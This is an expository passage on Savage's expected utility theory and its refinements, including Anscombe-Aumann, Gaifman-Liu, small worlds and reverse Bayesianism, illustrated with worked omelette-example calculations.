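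A ranking of this kind isn't enough to determine numerical probabilities. With only two states, it shows only that the cook thinks the egg is more likely to be good than rotten, which fits any probability above 0.5. Some rankings have all the required properties but agree with no assignment of probabilities. Gaifman and Liu cite an example from 1959 that ranks the events formed from just five states.

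P6 solves both problems by ensuring that the agent can divide the states as finely as it likes. Suppose the cook also considers ten tosses of a coin that he regards as fair, meaning that he is indifferent between betting on any one of the 1,024 possible sequences and any other. He would rather bet that the egg is good than bet on a set of 921 sequences, but he would rather bet on a set of 922 sequences than on the egg. His probability that the egg is good is therefore between 921/1,024 and 922/1,024 (about 0.8994 and 0.9004). More tosses narrow this range toward a single number, which is his probability.

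Savage used P6 to construct equally likely events instead of assuming a fair coin. P6 lets us divide any event that isn't null into two parts and a leftover, so that neither part is more likely than the other part together with the leftover. We then share most of the leftover between the two parts, so that the new leftover is at most half as likely as the old one, and repeat this forever. The two parts, with everything they have received, are equally likely halves of the event. By halving the halves, we can divide the states into as many equally likely events as we want and use them as we used the sequences of coin tosses.

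Abdellaoui and Wakker have a simpler method for measuring how likely an event is. They choose a small event as a ruler and mark off other events that are exactly as likely, until what remains is less likely than the ruler. They then count how many of these events together are as likely as the one they want to measure, and repeat the process with a smaller ruler.

The resulting probability is unique and finitely additive, where finitely additive means that if two events can't happen together, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. Savage did not require this for infinitely many events at once. According to Gaifman and Liu, he thought the stronger condition belonged to advanced mathematics, and that a rational agent shouldn't need to be a professional mathematician.

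### From probabilities to utilities

Once events have probabilities, every act with finitely many outcomes determines a lottery. Savage showed that the agent is indifferent between acts that determine the same lottery, and that its preferences over these lotteries satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Their theorem then gives the utility function.

Abdellaoui and Wakker avoid lotteries by using an event instead of a spinner in the standard gamble. P2 lets them replace each outcome of an act with such a gamble without affecting the rest of the act, and the argument then continues as it did for lotteries.

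For acts with finitely many outcomes, the conclusion is that

f ≼ g exactly when Σ P(f yields x) · u(x) ≤ Σ P(g yields x) · u(x),

where each sum runs over the outcomes. As before, u is unique except for its unit and its zero point. P7 extends the result to acts with infinitely many outcomes, with an integral in place of the sum. In that full version, which Molnar (2017) restates in *A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility*, the utility function must also be bounded. An agent that satisfies all seven postulates therefore has the upper and lower limits on utility that Hoeffding's inequality requires.

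### Why two states are not enough

The omelette example cannot satisfy P6 by itself. Consider a bet that yields a six-egg omelette if the egg is rotten and a ruined breakfast if it is good. The cook prefers this bet to a ruined breakfast for certain. P6 requires that we can divide the states so finely that the cook would still prefer the bet if we replaced the certain ruin with a six-egg omelette in any one part. But however we divide the two states, one part must contain the state in which the egg is rotten. Replacing the ruin with an omelette throughout that part gives a result at least as good as the bet, so the cook no longer prefers the bet.

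The same argument rules out any finite number of states. One non-null state must be the least likely, and whichever part contains it is too large.

Adding coin tosses to the description of the states removes the obstacle. The cook's expected utility is 0.90 for using the bowl and 0.87 for using the saucer. Five tosses divide the states into 32 equally likely parts. If a ruined breakfast replaces the bowl's outcomes in one part, the bowl's expected utility falls by 0.9/32, or about 0.028, and still exceeds the saucer's. Smaller gaps require more tosses, so to satisfy P6 in full, the states must describe an endless series of tosses, even though the tosses are irrelevant to the cook's decision about the egg.

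Abdellaoui and Wakker replace P6 with two weaker conditions. The first rules out an infinite sequence of equally likely, non-null events, no two of which can happen together. The second requires that, if improving an act throughout an event would move it from worse than another act to better, then improving it in some part of that event would make the two acts equally good. These conditions allow some finite sets of states, but only if the non-null states are equally likely and the agent distinguishes just two levels of outcome. The omelette example still doesn't meet them, because its states aren't equally likely and the cook distinguishes six levels of outcome.

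### Anscombe and Aumann's shorter route

In 1963, Anscombe and Aumann found an easier way to derive probabilities by letting each act yield a lottery in each state. HET Website's *The Anscombe-Aumann Approach* compares this to a horse race in which the winnings are a ticket for a roulette wheel. The agent forms its own beliefs about the race, but everyone knows the odds on the wheel.

To mix two acts, we mix their lotteries in each state. Anscombe and Aumann assume that the agent's ranking of acts satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. With finitely many states, it follows that the agent maximises a sum of the form

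U(f) = Σₛ Σₓ f(s)(x) · uₛ(x),

where f(s)(x) is the probability that act f gives to outcome x in state s. Each state has its own utility function uₛ, and so far no probabilities of states have appeared. For the cook, one such pair of functions runs from 0 to 0.9 if the egg is good and from 0 to 0.1 if it is rotten.

They then assume that the agent strictly prefers some act to another, and that it ranks lotteries the same way in every non-null state. Since two utility functions that represent the same ranking of lotteries can differ only in unit and zero point, each uₛ must equal bₛ · u + aₛ for a single function u. Here bₛ measures how much state s counts. Dividing each bₛ by the sum of all the b's gives the probabilities, which for the cook are 0.9 and 0.1.

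This method works with two states and needs no coin tosses, because the lotteries already provide a scale as fine as needed. But it takes some probabilities as given to derive others, which Savage had wanted to avoid. The agent also has many more options to compare. Even if the lotteries use only whole percentages, the cook can assign any of 96,560,646 lotteries to each state, which gives about 9.3 × 10¹⁵ acts.

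### What the agent has to rank

P1 applies to all 36 acts in the omelette example, but the cook can carry out only three of them. If ten yes-or-no facts matter to him, there are 1,024 states, and P1 applies to 6¹⁰²⁴ acts, or about 10⁷⁹⁷.

Molnar argues that this is not restrictive, because we can add hypothetical acts without changing the agent's preferences among the original ones. That is true, but the agent must also have preferences about the added acts. An agent that follows the rule "bowl if the egg is in date, otherwise saucer" can choose between those two acts, but the rule doesn't determine its preferences about any others.

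As with lotteries, an agent that already has probabilities and utilities can compare any two acts by calculating their expected utilities, without considering all the others. For the ten facts, it needs only 1,023 probabilities and four utilities to do this. The number of acts is more of a problem for the claim that probabilities and utilities merely summarise preferences, since a bounded agent could hardly have formed all those preferences one by one.

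### Acts that could never happen

Many of the 36 acts in the omelette example are impossible whatever the cook's abilities, because they assign to a state an outcome that cannot occur in it. In Savage's table, three outcomes occur only if the egg is good, and the other three only if it is rotten, so only nine acts (3 × 3) assign to each state an outcome that can occur in it. The cook can carry out three of these. The other six are easy enough to imagine, but they would require him to know the egg's condition in advance. One example is breaking the egg into the bowl if it is good and throwing it away if it is rotten.

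Each of the other 27 acts assigns a state an outcome that couldn't occur in it. One of them yields a six-egg omelette whether the sixth egg is good or rotten. Gaifman and Liu observe that the cook would have to make a good six-egg omelette from five good eggs and a rotten one. He might be able to imagine this, but Savage's theory also requires him to rank the act alongside those he could actually perform.

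All six constant acts are among these 27. Savage needs constant acts because he uses them to compare outcomes, and his proof requires one for every outcome. Gaifman and Liu illustrate the difficulty with the example of a traveller who chooses to fly rather than take the train and finds at the airport that the airline has cancelled the flight. "Arrived by plane at a certain time" is a possible outcome if the flight operates. But the constant act for this outcome would yield it, or one of equal value, even if the flight did not leave.

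Savage could reply that only the value of an outcome matters, and that the traveller can imagine something equally good in the state where the flight doesn't leave, perhaps a refund and a lift from a friend. But to find an equally good substitute, the traveller must already be able to compare outcomes in different states, and constant acts were supposed to make that comparison possible.

### Gaifman and Liu's two results

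Gaifman and Liu show that Savage's theory can do without some of these demands, including one about the events to which the agent assigns probabilities. When Savage combined the pieces from infinitely many divisions, he had to assume that the result was also an event. Mathematicians call a collection of events that allows this a σ-algebra. In a theory that satisfies P6, a σ-algebra has too many members to fit in a single list, even an infinite one.

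Gaifman and Liu avoid the infinite step. They divide an event into two parts and a leftover, then divide each part in the same way, building a tree. They show how to make all the leftovers together as unlikely as they like, without eliminating them. They can then add the leftovers to one of the parts with little effect on its probability. This produces nearly equal divisions of any size, which are enough to determine a unique probability. Abdellaoui and Wakker note that Igor Kopylov had also managed without a σ-algebra in 2007.

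As a result, the events can form a countable collection, which means they fit in a single infinite list. The cook's collection could contain every event he can describe by the egg's condition and a finite number of coin tosses. It would include "the egg is good and the third toss lands heads" but not "half of all the tosses land heads in the long run." A bounded agent could write down any single event in the collection, though there would still be infinitely many. The agent also loses the guarantee of exact proportions. It can find an event whose probability is as close to one half as it likes, but perhaps none whose probability is exactly one half.

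Gaifman and Liu's other result concerns constant acts. If every act has finitely many possible outcomes, two constant acts are enough, provided the agent prefers one to the other. Suppose the cook could have breakfast at a café or go without breakfast, whatever the condition of the egg. We give the café breakfast a utility of 1 and no breakfast a utility of 0. Let a be the six-egg omelette, which can occur only if the egg is good. We offer the cook two acts:

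- a six-egg omelette if the egg is good, and no breakfast otherwise
- a café breakfast if the egg is good and certain coin tosses come up, and no breakfast otherwise

Suppose the cook is indifferent when the combined probability of the good egg and the tosses is 0.72. The probability of a good egg is 0.9, so the utility of the omelette is u(a) = 0.72/0.9 = 0.8. The cook has never had to consider a six-egg omelette made with a rotten egg.

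The two café outcomes bring the total to eight, so Savage's framework would include 8² = 64 acts. Gaifman and Liu need only the 5² = 25 acts that assign each state an outcome that is possible in it. This reduction helps little with larger problems. If five outcomes were possible in each of 1,024 states, there would still be about 10⁷¹⁶ acts to rank.

They do not show that their second result extends to acts with infinitely many outcomes, and they argue that practical decisions don't need it to. Savage had considered a similar argument, that rounding the length of a human life to the nearest microsecond leaves only finitely many possible outcomes. But he thought that if this reasoning were sound, it would make infinite sets irrelevant to all of applied mathematics.

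Gaifman and Liu call their theory more realistic because it does not require the agent to take impossible fantasies seriously. They keep Savage's assumption that the agent has unlimited powers of deduction and add that it should have unlimited computing power.

### When an outcome's value depends on the state

Savage's method infers probabilities from bets, assuming that the prize is worth the same whichever state occurs. Aumann questioned this assumption in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (published 1987). His example is a man whose wife needs a dangerous operation. The man loves her so much that money would mean little to him if she died. He thinks she has an even chance of surviving, but he would rather win $100 if she survives than win it if a fair coin lands heads.

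According to Savage's definition, the man thinks his wife's survival is more likely than heads. Suppose he actually thinks her chance of survival is 1/2, and the $100 is worth 1 to him if she lives and 0.2 if she dies. The bet on her survival is then worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, while the bet on the coin is worth 0.5 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.3. He would be indifferent between the bet on her survival and a spinner with a 5/6 chance of paying $100. An observer who assumed the money was worth the same to him in both states would conclude that he thought her chance of survival was 5/6 rather than 1/2.

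More choices of the same kind would not correct this error, as the omelette shows. Suppose another cook thinks that the egg is equally likely to be good or rotten, but the smell of a rotten egg dulls his interest in breakfast. Each outcome is worth 1.8 times its original utility to him if the egg is good, and 0.2 times if it is rotten. His expected utility for using the saucer is

0.5 × 1.8 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.87,

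which is the same as before. Every other act also keeps its old value, because only the product of probability and utility affects the ranking, and 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9 while 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The two cooks therefore make the same choices throughout Savage's framework, and throughout Anscombe and Aumann's too, although they disagree about the egg.

P3 and P4 don't distinguish between the two cooks. P3 requires the agent to rank outcomes in the same order in every state, which both cooks do, but it doesn't require the gaps in utility between them to be the same size in every state. The probability in Savage's theorem is unique only among accounts in which each outcome has the same utility in every state.

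If the outcome includes whether the wife survives, "$100 with my wife alive" and "$100 after her death" can have different utilities. But a constant act must then yield "$100 with my wife alive" even in the state where the operation kills her. Savage accepted this in his reply later that month, writing that he could contemplate the wife's dying in the medical sense and yet returning to her husband in good health. In his framework, then, the value of an outcome may depend on the state if the outcome leaves out something the agent cares about, but including it may make the constant acts impossible.

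The economist Jacques Drèze, who published the letters as an appendix to one of his essays, proposed that observers also consider choices that affect which state occurs. How much the husband would pay for a better surgeon is evidence of how much he values his wife's survival, which an observer cannot infer from his bets alone. Savage's framework excludes such choices because it requires that the agent's choice not affect which state occurs. An observer could also use the agent's reports about its beliefs. Either way, the observer needs something besides a ranking of Savage's acts to separate belief from desire.

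### What the separation makes possible

States must be defined so that they don't depend on the agent's acts. Suppose the cook is deciding whether to put his eggs in the fridge or leave them out until Friday. Whether the eggs will be rotten on Friday depends on his choice, so "rotten on Friday" can't be a state. A state must specify what would happen under each choice, such as "good if refrigerated, rotten if left out". With two choices and two results, there are 2² = 4 such states. With ten choices and six results, there are 6¹⁰, or about 60 million. The agent also assigns no probabilities to its own acts, which some critics consider a defect.

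In return, the agent can learn. With states, unlike lotteries, the cook can revise his probabilities when his egg floats. Suppose good eggs float with probability 0.1 and rotten ones with probability 0.9. By the usual rule for conditional probability,

P(good given floating) = P(good and floating) / P(floating) = 0.09/0.18 = 0.5.

The utilities don't change, but the expected utilities of the three acts become 0.5 for the bowl, 0.75 for the saucer and 0.675 for throwing the egg away, so the cook should now use the saucer. The rule for revising his probabilities follows from Savage's definition of preference given an event. When the cook compares acts given that the egg floats, only their outcomes in the states where it floats count.

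This assumes that whatever the agent might learn is an event, and that it can combine and negate events freely. Borhani and Green (2016), in *A Parsimonious Theory of Evidence-Based Choice*, describe evidence without this structure. For example, someone tosses two coins and tells the agent only that at least one landed heads, but might give a fuller report later. Borhani and Green prove that an agent's choices given such evidence can obey principles much like the sure-thing principle even when no probabilities and utilities fit those choices. Some probabilities and utilities do fit if the possible pieces of evidence form a tree, in which each more detailed report refines just one less detailed report.

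The cook can also calculate what information is worth. If he knew the egg's condition before deciding, he could use the bowl for a good egg and throw a rotten one away. The expected utility of that plan is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.97, compared with 0.90 for using the bowl without knowing. Perfect information, if getting it took no effort, would therefore be worth 0.07 to him. The saucer provides the same information, but having to wash it lowers his utility by 0.1 in either state, so he shouldn't use it when the chance of a good egg is 0.9.

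Finally, the cook can reuse his beliefs when his aims change. If a guest who hates waste comes to breakfast, he can replace his own utilities with hers and keep the same probability that the egg is good.

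## Small worlds: simplified decisions and how they grow

Savage knew that his states and acts could multiply without limit. In his omelette example, if the cook isn't sure whether one rotten egg spoils an omelette, Savage would divide each state of the egg in two, one for each answer. If a ruined omelette would force another decision, "break into bowl" becomes several acts, such as breaking the egg into the bowl and having toast if that goes wrong, so a chain of decisions becomes a single choice between plans.

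Savage summed up this approach with the proverb "Look before you leap", and its rival with "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". Suppose the cook makes five yes-or-no observations in a morning and chooses between two acts after each. A full plan must include a choice for every series of observations he might have made. That is 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 choices, so he has 2⁶² plans to compare (about 4.6 × 10¹⁸). If he instead waits to make each choice until it comes up, he makes only five. Savage thought it "utterly ridiculous" to plan a whole life in advance, because people could not do anything remotely like it. He thought we could not even plan a picnic or play chess this way.

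Savage still kept "Look before you leap" as his subject. He argued that crossing a bridge when we come to it means confining our attention to a world small enough for us to look before we leap. The omelette table describes such a small world. Savage had no general rule for choosing one, and suspected that the choice would always take judgement and experience.

### Building a small world

A small world simplifies a full description called the grand world. Savage illustrated how the two are related with a man called Jones, who can buy a sedan, buy a convertible at the same price, or keep his thousand dollars. Each option leads to a single outcome in Jones's small world, such as "owning the convertible", but what that outcome will be like for him is uncertain. The convertible will be worth having only if he gets his long holiday somewhere warm, and he will regret buying either car if illness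 in the family leaves him short of money.

In Savage's construction, a small-world state is a set of grand-world states, and a small-world outcome is a grand-world act. The outcome's utility is the expected utility of that act.

Drechsler (2012), in *Rationality, Decisions and Large Worlds*, illustrates this with a version of the omelette example from Shafer's *Savage Revisited* (1986). The cook has a guest who can taste whether the first five eggs are less than 36 hours old. The small-world state "the sixth egg is good" now contains two more detailed states, one with the first five eggs fresh and one with them stale. The outcome "six-egg omelette" becomes an act that yields a superb omelette if those five eggs are fresh and an ordinary one if they are stale. If the superb omelette has a utility of 1.1 and the ordinary one 0.9, and fresh eggs are as likely as stale ones, the small-world outcome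 has a utility of 0.5 × 1.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1. The 1 in the cook's original table could have been an average of this kind.

A small-world act assigns a small-world outcome to each small-world state, so it corresponds to exactly one grand-world act. The agent ranks small-world acts the same way it ranks the corresponding grand-world acts. If the grand world satisfies Savage's postulates, the small world satisfies P1 and P2, and it also satisfies P7 if it has finitely many outcomes.

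A small world may violate the other postulates. Its outcomes may leave out too much to satisfy P3, as the cook's hot and cold drinks did, and it may have too few states to satisfy P6. But Savage was encouraged by the thought that one could, without great difficulty, make any small world satisfy every postulate by enlarging it a little.

### Right choices, wrong probabilities

However, a small world can satisfy all seven postulates and still give the wrong probabilities. Suppose a guest will come to breakfast with probability 0.5. A six-egg omelette is better than a five-egg one by 3 units of utility if the guest comes, and by 1 unit if the cook eats alone. The cook's small world has only these two omelettes as outcomes, and its states specify whether the guest comes and how a series of unrelated coin tosses turns out.

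Someone offers the cook a bet that gives him the larger omelette if the guest comes and the smaller one otherwise. This bet is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 more than the smaller omelette for certain. The opposite bet is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 more, and the larger omelette for certain is worth 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 more. The bet on the guest is therefore exactly as good as tossing the coins for a 0.75 chance of the larger omelette. By Savage's method, the cook's probability that the guest will come is 0.75.

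In general, let g and h be two small-world outcomes, with h the better one. If B is an event with probability P(B) in the grand world, the small world gives it the probability

Q(B) = P(B) · E(h − g given B) / E(h − g),

where E(h − g) is the expected difference in utility between the two outcomes. Q(B) is the share of that difference that comes from B, here 1.5 out of 2. Equivalently, the small world multiplies the true odds of B by the ratio of the difference inside B to the difference outside it. The guest's odds rise from 1:1 to 3:1. The formula also gives 5/6 for Aumann's husband, whose prize was worth five times as much to him if his wife survived.

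Savage's example uses a square with sides of length 1. A grand-world state is a point (x, y) in the square, and the small world records only x. The outcomes are nothing and multiples of a prize whose size depends on the point. If the prize is x + y, it averages 1 over the whole square but more over the right half. A point is equally likely to fall in either half, but in the small world the right half has probability 0.625.

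Savage called a small world that satisfies the postulates a pseudo-microcosm, and one that also gives the right probabilities a microcosm. He was surprised to find that only the probabilities can be wrong. The small-world utilities, combined with Q, always rank the small-world acts correctly. In the example, the value of the bet on the guest under Q is 0.75 × 2 = 1.5, which is correct.

The cook runs into trouble when he uses 0.75 for another decision, such as how much to offer for a ticket that pays £1 if the guest comes. If money is worth the same to him whether or not the guest comes, the ticket is worth 50p, but he might pay 70p for it.

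An agent that starts from its beliefs and calculates what to do can make the opposite mistake. If the cook correctly believes that the guest has a 0.5 chance of coming, and values the larger omelette at its average advantage of 2, he will calculate that each bet is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1. He would then bet that the guest will stay away if that bet came with a bonus of 0.1. But that bet is worth only 0.6 with the bonus, while the bet that the guest will come is worth 1.5. So an agent with accurate probabilities and average utilities can still choose badly, because it averaged the utilities before calculating what each bet is worth.

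The error is sometimes small. Suppose all six eggs come from one carton, so if the first five are fresh, the sixth is certainly good. There is a 0.5 chance that the eggs are fresh, a 0.4 chance that they are stale and the sixth is good, and a 0.1 chance that they are stale and the sixth is rotten. If a six-egg omelette is better than no omelette by 1.1 units of utility with fresh eggs and by 0.9 with stale ones, the probability of a good sixth egg inferred from bets with these two prizes would be 0.91 instead of 0.90.

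### Why the check needs the grand world

The small-world probabilities are right if, for every event B that isn't null,

E(h − g given B) = E(h − g).

In other words, learning that B has happened must not change how much better h is than g on average. In a small world that satisfies the postulates, this only has to hold for one pair of outcomes that differ in value. It holds if each of the two outcomes has the same utility in every grand-world state. Gaifman and Liu also require two such outcomes, which they use to measure the rest.

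The agent can't check this condition from its preferences in the small world, because it can infer from them only the product of a probability and a difference in utility. To separate the two, it has to average over the detailed states inside B. It also can't easily tell whether an outcome has the same utility everywhere, because anything the small world leaves out might affect it. Savage admitted that the condition seemed "incapable of verification without taking the grand world much too seriously". In conversation, Francesco Brambilla had forced him to accept that even the idea of a grand-world outcome had this problem.

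Savage thought people were unlikely to be misled in practice, but he saw the lack of a usable test as a reason for caution. His best example of a case that meets the condition was a lottery in which someone draws numbered tickets from a drum. The numbers usually affect a person's life only through the prizes, so they don't change what a car or a thousand dollars is worth. The condition holds if the draw is independent of everything that affects the value of the prizes.

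A bounded agent can often make this kind of judgement without going through possible worlds. The cook doesn't need to list everything a coin might affect to judge that it won't change how much he likes omelettes. But he can't dismiss illness, the weather or a guest so easily, and those are the sorts of things he most needs probabilities for.

### Working without a grand world

The philosopher James Joyce, in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), held that someone who settles a decision in a small world is committed to thinking that she would make the same choice in the grand world. Her small-world answer is then an estimate of her grand-world choice, and she can test it without constructing the grand world. The cook might ask whether any one further fact would change his mind. Once he considers how much more a large omelette matters when he has company, he can see that the guest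 affects both the bet and the value of the prize. Such checks can uncover a mistake, but they can't establish that none remain.

Drechsler doubts that there is a coherent grand world to estimate, and quotes Shafer's description of it as "an outrageous fiction". She argues that any model leaves something out, and since any detail might matter, there is no principled way to decide what the grand world could omit.

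Shafer emphasised that people construct their small worlds, as well as their probabilities and preferences. In his view, an expected utility analysis is an argument by analogy that compares the decision with a gambler's decision in a pure game of chance. The analogy may or may not be convincing, and sometimes a different argument is better.

This explains the guest example simply. In a game of chance, a prize is worth the same wherever the wheel stops, but the cook's larger omelette is worth more if the guest comes. The cook can see why the comparison with a game of chance fails without considering a grand world. But if expected utility is only one kind of argument, someone who violates Savage's postulates has not necessarily made a mistake. Shafer was willing to revise Savage's standard of rational choice because he thought the case for it relied on assumptions that research on people's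 actual choices had refuted.

The economist Ken Binmore draws a sharper boundary in *Making decisions in large worlds*, which defines a small world as one in which you can plan for every situation before it arises, and a large world as one in which you can't. His *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017) compares people who apply Savage's theory everywhere to people who insist on using Euclid's geometry for triangles on the surface of the earth. The angles of a small triangle on the ground add up to very nearly 180 degrees, but those of a large one can add up to much more.

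According to Binmore, the size of the world matters because of the work an agent has to do before it can use the theory. It starts with gut feelings and imagines each course that events might take. It then asks what it would believe in each case, and adjusts the answers until they are consistent. Suppose the cook thinks his egg has a 0.9 chance of being good and a 0.18 chance of floating. His gut tells him that the chance of a good egg would be 0.3 if it floated and 0.95 if it sank. These answers average

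0.18 × 0.3 + 0.82 × 0.95 ≈ 0.83,

so they conflict with his 0.9. After some thought, he might settle on 0.5 if it floats and about 0.988 if it sinks, which average 0.9. In Binmore's account, the agent's initial probabilities come out of this process, and Bayes' rule merely saves it from having to remember all the adjusted answers. With a dozen yes-or-no observations, there would be 4,096 complete sets of results to consider.

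Binmore presents this as Savage's own reason for confining his theory to small worlds, but that goes beyond what Savage wrote. Savage's stated objection to planning everything was that nobody could do it. He used a grand world, in which he took his theory to hold, to judge whether a small world was adequate, although he said he was talking about the grand world "tongue in cheek". Binmore's argument doesn't depend on this reading of Savage, because an agent that can't foresee what it might learn can't adjust its beliefs about it in advance.

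### Possibilities nobody had thought of

An agent may also leave something out of its small world without realising. The cook has assumed that his sixth egg is either good or rotten, and it has never occurred to him that someone might have hard-boiled it. When he does think of this, he can't use Bayes' rule to revise his probabilities, because the rule applies when he learns that an event he had already considered has happened.

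He could try reserving some probability for "something I haven't thought of", but he would then have to specify what breaking the egg into the bowl leads to in that state, which he can't do. Drechsler's models apply to agents that know their description may be incomplete. She thinks it is unclear what a theory of rational choice could recommend to an agent that doesn't know this.

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule in 2013 for revising probabilities after such a discovery. If the cook gives the hard-boiled egg a probability of 0.05, he multiplies his other probabilities by 0.95. The probability of a good egg falls from 0.9 to 0.855, and that of a rotten egg from 0.1 to 0.095, so a good egg is still nine times as likely as a rotten one. They call this reverse Bayesianism, because Bayes' rule reverses it. If the cook later found out that the egg wasn't hard-boiled,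 he would divide the two remaining probabilities by 0.95 and return to 0.9 and 0.1.

Dietrich (2016), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, explains that Karni and Vierø start with acts and define a state as a function from acts to outcomes, so each state specifies what every act would lead to. With three acts and six outcomes, there are 6³ = 216 states, although the cook regards nearly all of them as impossible. A seventh outcome, such as a five-egg omelette with a boiled egg on the side, adds 127 states, for a total of 7³ = 343. A fourth act would instead divide each of the original 216 states into six, for a total of 6⁴ = 1,296. The agent can thus discover new states that nobody listed beforehand. Like Anscombe and Aumann, Karni and Vierø take lotteries with known probabilities as given.

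For a bounded agent, the rule saves work. The cook's expected utilities were 0.90 for the bowl and 0.87 for the saucer. Since he has multiplied all the old probabilities by 0.95, the bowl's lead from the old states shrinks from 0.03 to 0.0285. He only has to compare the two acts in the new state, where the egg is hard-boiled. The saucer would have to be better by more than 0.0285/0.05 = 0.57 in that state to change his decision. It clearly isn't, so he doesn't need to redo the rest of his calculation.

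The cook can't get the 0.05 from the rule. Binmore suggests that, right after such a surprise, the agent has just its old probabilities to go on, and that these may give only a range for an event that isn't one of the old events. The event's lower probability is that of the largest old event inside it, and its upper probability is that of the smallest old event that contains it. If by "good" the cook had meant only "not rotten", a hard-boiled egg would be a kind of good egg, and its probability would lie between 0 and 0.9.

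To decide, Binmore's agent takes a weighted average of the two limits, and this average may be arithmetic or geometric. With equal weights, the arithmetic average is 0.45 and the geometric average is 0. Neither is a sensible probability for finding a hard-boiled egg among the raw ones. The cook knows roughly how often people boil eggs and put them back, even though he had not thought of it until now, but the method does not use that knowledge.

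### When the old ratios should change

Thinking of a new possibility can also give an agent good reason to change its mind about the old ones. Suppose the cook's egg has a pencil cross on its shell. As far as he knows, his flatmate marks an egg only when she thinks it is old. He believes that she marks 90% of rotten eggs and, by mistake, 5% of good ones. Before he saw the cross, he gave the egg a 0.9 chance of being good. He now compares two probabilities:

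- good and marked: 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045
- rotten and marked: 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09

He concludes that the egg is twice as likely to be rotten as good. Then he realises that she may also mark the eggs their neighbour gives them, which are always good. If he thinks that another 40% of good eggs have a cross for this reason, the chance that an egg is both good and marked rises by 0.36, to 0.405. The egg is now 4.5 times as likely to be good as rotten. If he had kept the old ratio between good and rotten, he would still think it was probably rotten.

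Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson raised this kind of objection in 2021. In one of their examples, a person wonders whether the film at a local cinema is a thriller or a comedy, and whether it is in French or German. She then realises that the difficulty of the language also matters. She expects easy language because the cinema's owner is rather simple-minded, and she associates easy language with thrillers. She therefore becomes more confident that the film is a thriller, although she has only thought of a new distinction.

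A defender of the rule can reply that in such cases the agent has both thought of a new possibility and reinterpreted evidence it already had. The cook can apply reverse Bayesianism to the probabilities he held before he saw the cross, which keeps good eggs nine times as likely as rotten ones. He then uses Bayes' rule to update on the cross in light of both explanations and gets 4.5 to 1. This is a plausible account of what he should believe, but it removes much of the rule's advantage for a bounded agent. He has to remember what he believed before each piece of evidence and work through the evidence again, rather than just multiply his current probabilities by a constant.

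Anna Mahtani objects that the rule can contradict itself. Someone staying at Bob's flat hears singing in the shower. She knows that Bob is a tenant and that his landlord lives there too. Suppose she thinks each is equally likely to be the singer. She also gives "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" the same probability. Then she realises that there may be another tenant. The rule requires the landlord to remain as likely as Bob and as likely as "a tenant", which leaves no probability for the other tenant.

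She can avoid the problem by applying the rule to only one of the two descriptions, but her answer then depends on which one she picks. Suppose she gives the other tenant a probability of 0.2. If she treats the landlord and Bob as equally likely, each gets 0.4. If she treats the landlord and "a tenant" as equally likely, the landlord gets 0.5 and Bob gets 0.3. A defender of the rule can reply that it applies to the old states, and that the old state was that Bob was singing. That seems natural here, but an agent with rougher ideas may not know which of its new possibilities corresponds to the old one.

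### Savage's theorem with changing awareness

Dietrich avoids this ambiguity by describing the agent from the outside, using a set of objective states and a set of objective outcomes. In each context, the agent has its own states and outcomes, each of which groups together some of the objective ones. The agent's description can leave possibilities out or fail to distinguish them. A planner choosing a site for a nuclear power station on an island might not think of a tsunami at all, or might think of one without considering which direction it would come from. Likewise, the cook left out hard-boiled eggs and failed to distinguish fresh eggs from stale ones.

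In each context, the agent ranks every act that assigns one of its current outcomes to each of its current states. Dietrich proves that these rankings satisfy six axioms exactly when the agent maximises expected utility in every context and follows three rules as its awareness changes:

- R1: The utilities of outcomes that the change doesn't affect may change only in their unit and zero point.
- R2: The probabilities of events that the change doesn't affect are all multiplied by the same number.
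- R3: Objective probabilities stay the same. (The agent's preferences determine which probabilities count as objective.)

R2 resembles reverse Bayesianism and multiplies the cook's probabilities by 0.95. R3 suits a fair coin, which should still have a 0.5 chance of landing heads after he has thought of hard-boiled eggs. R1 has no counterpart in Karni and Vierø's theory, where only probabilities change. Changing the unit and zero point of a utility scale doesn't affect choices within a context, but Dietrich finds that we can't always choose scales that keep utilities constant across contexts, because a scale that makes two contexts agree may put a third out of line with them.

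If the agent's awareness never changes, Dietrich's axioms reduce to Savage's, at least for finitely many outcomes. R1 and R2 then hold trivially, and R3 requires that the agent can always divide a non-null event into less likely parts.

Dietrich also allows an agent to give the same objective event different probabilities under different descriptions. Someone might think that war between two countries is likely, but that neither country is likely to attack the other, because she has overlooked that a war would require one of them to attack. R2 permits the difference in probabilities because dividing "war" into two kinds of attack affects the event.

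The objective states determine which new event is the same as an old one, so Mahtani's contradiction doesn't arise. But the theorist has to supply those states, which is awkward if the theorist is surprised too, for example if everyone's physics turns out to be wrong. The theory also doesn't answer Steele and Stefánsson's objection, because R2 still fixes the ratios between unaffected events.

The theory requires less of the agent at any one time than Savage's does. Every context may have finitely many states, and an agent with two states and two outcomes in mind has only four acts to rank. Across all contexts, the theory may require more. Four objective states can be grouped in 15 ways and six objective outcomes in 203, which gives 3,045 possible contexts even if the agent never leaves anything out. Dietrich doesn't require all of them to occur, but he assumes that any set of states the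 agent might have in mind can occur with any set of outcomes it might have in mind. The theorem therefore relies on preferences in contexts the agent may never be in.

Dietrich suggests that a small world grows when the agent's options require new concepts, which take effort to form. If someone offers the cook a bet on a coin, he starts to distinguish heads from tails. Until then, he can't represent the bet, and the theory doesn't predict whether he would take it.

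In *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, Hammond (2025) studies agents that plan only part of the way ahead. Where a branch of the decision tree stops, the agent uses its own evaluation of what lies beyond. Savage similarly gave "owning the convertible" a single utility in place of everything that might follow from it.

Savage also noted that a small world doesn't strictly need states. A collection of events is enough if it includes the negation of each of its events and every finite combination of them. *Subjective Expected Utility Theory with "Small Worlds"* similarly treats the grand world as a structure of events more general than a set of states, though the agent still constructs a set of states within it for each situation. Demski has suggested that many small worlds, suitably linked, would resemble the Jeffrey-Bolker framework,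 in which the agent ranks the events themselves.

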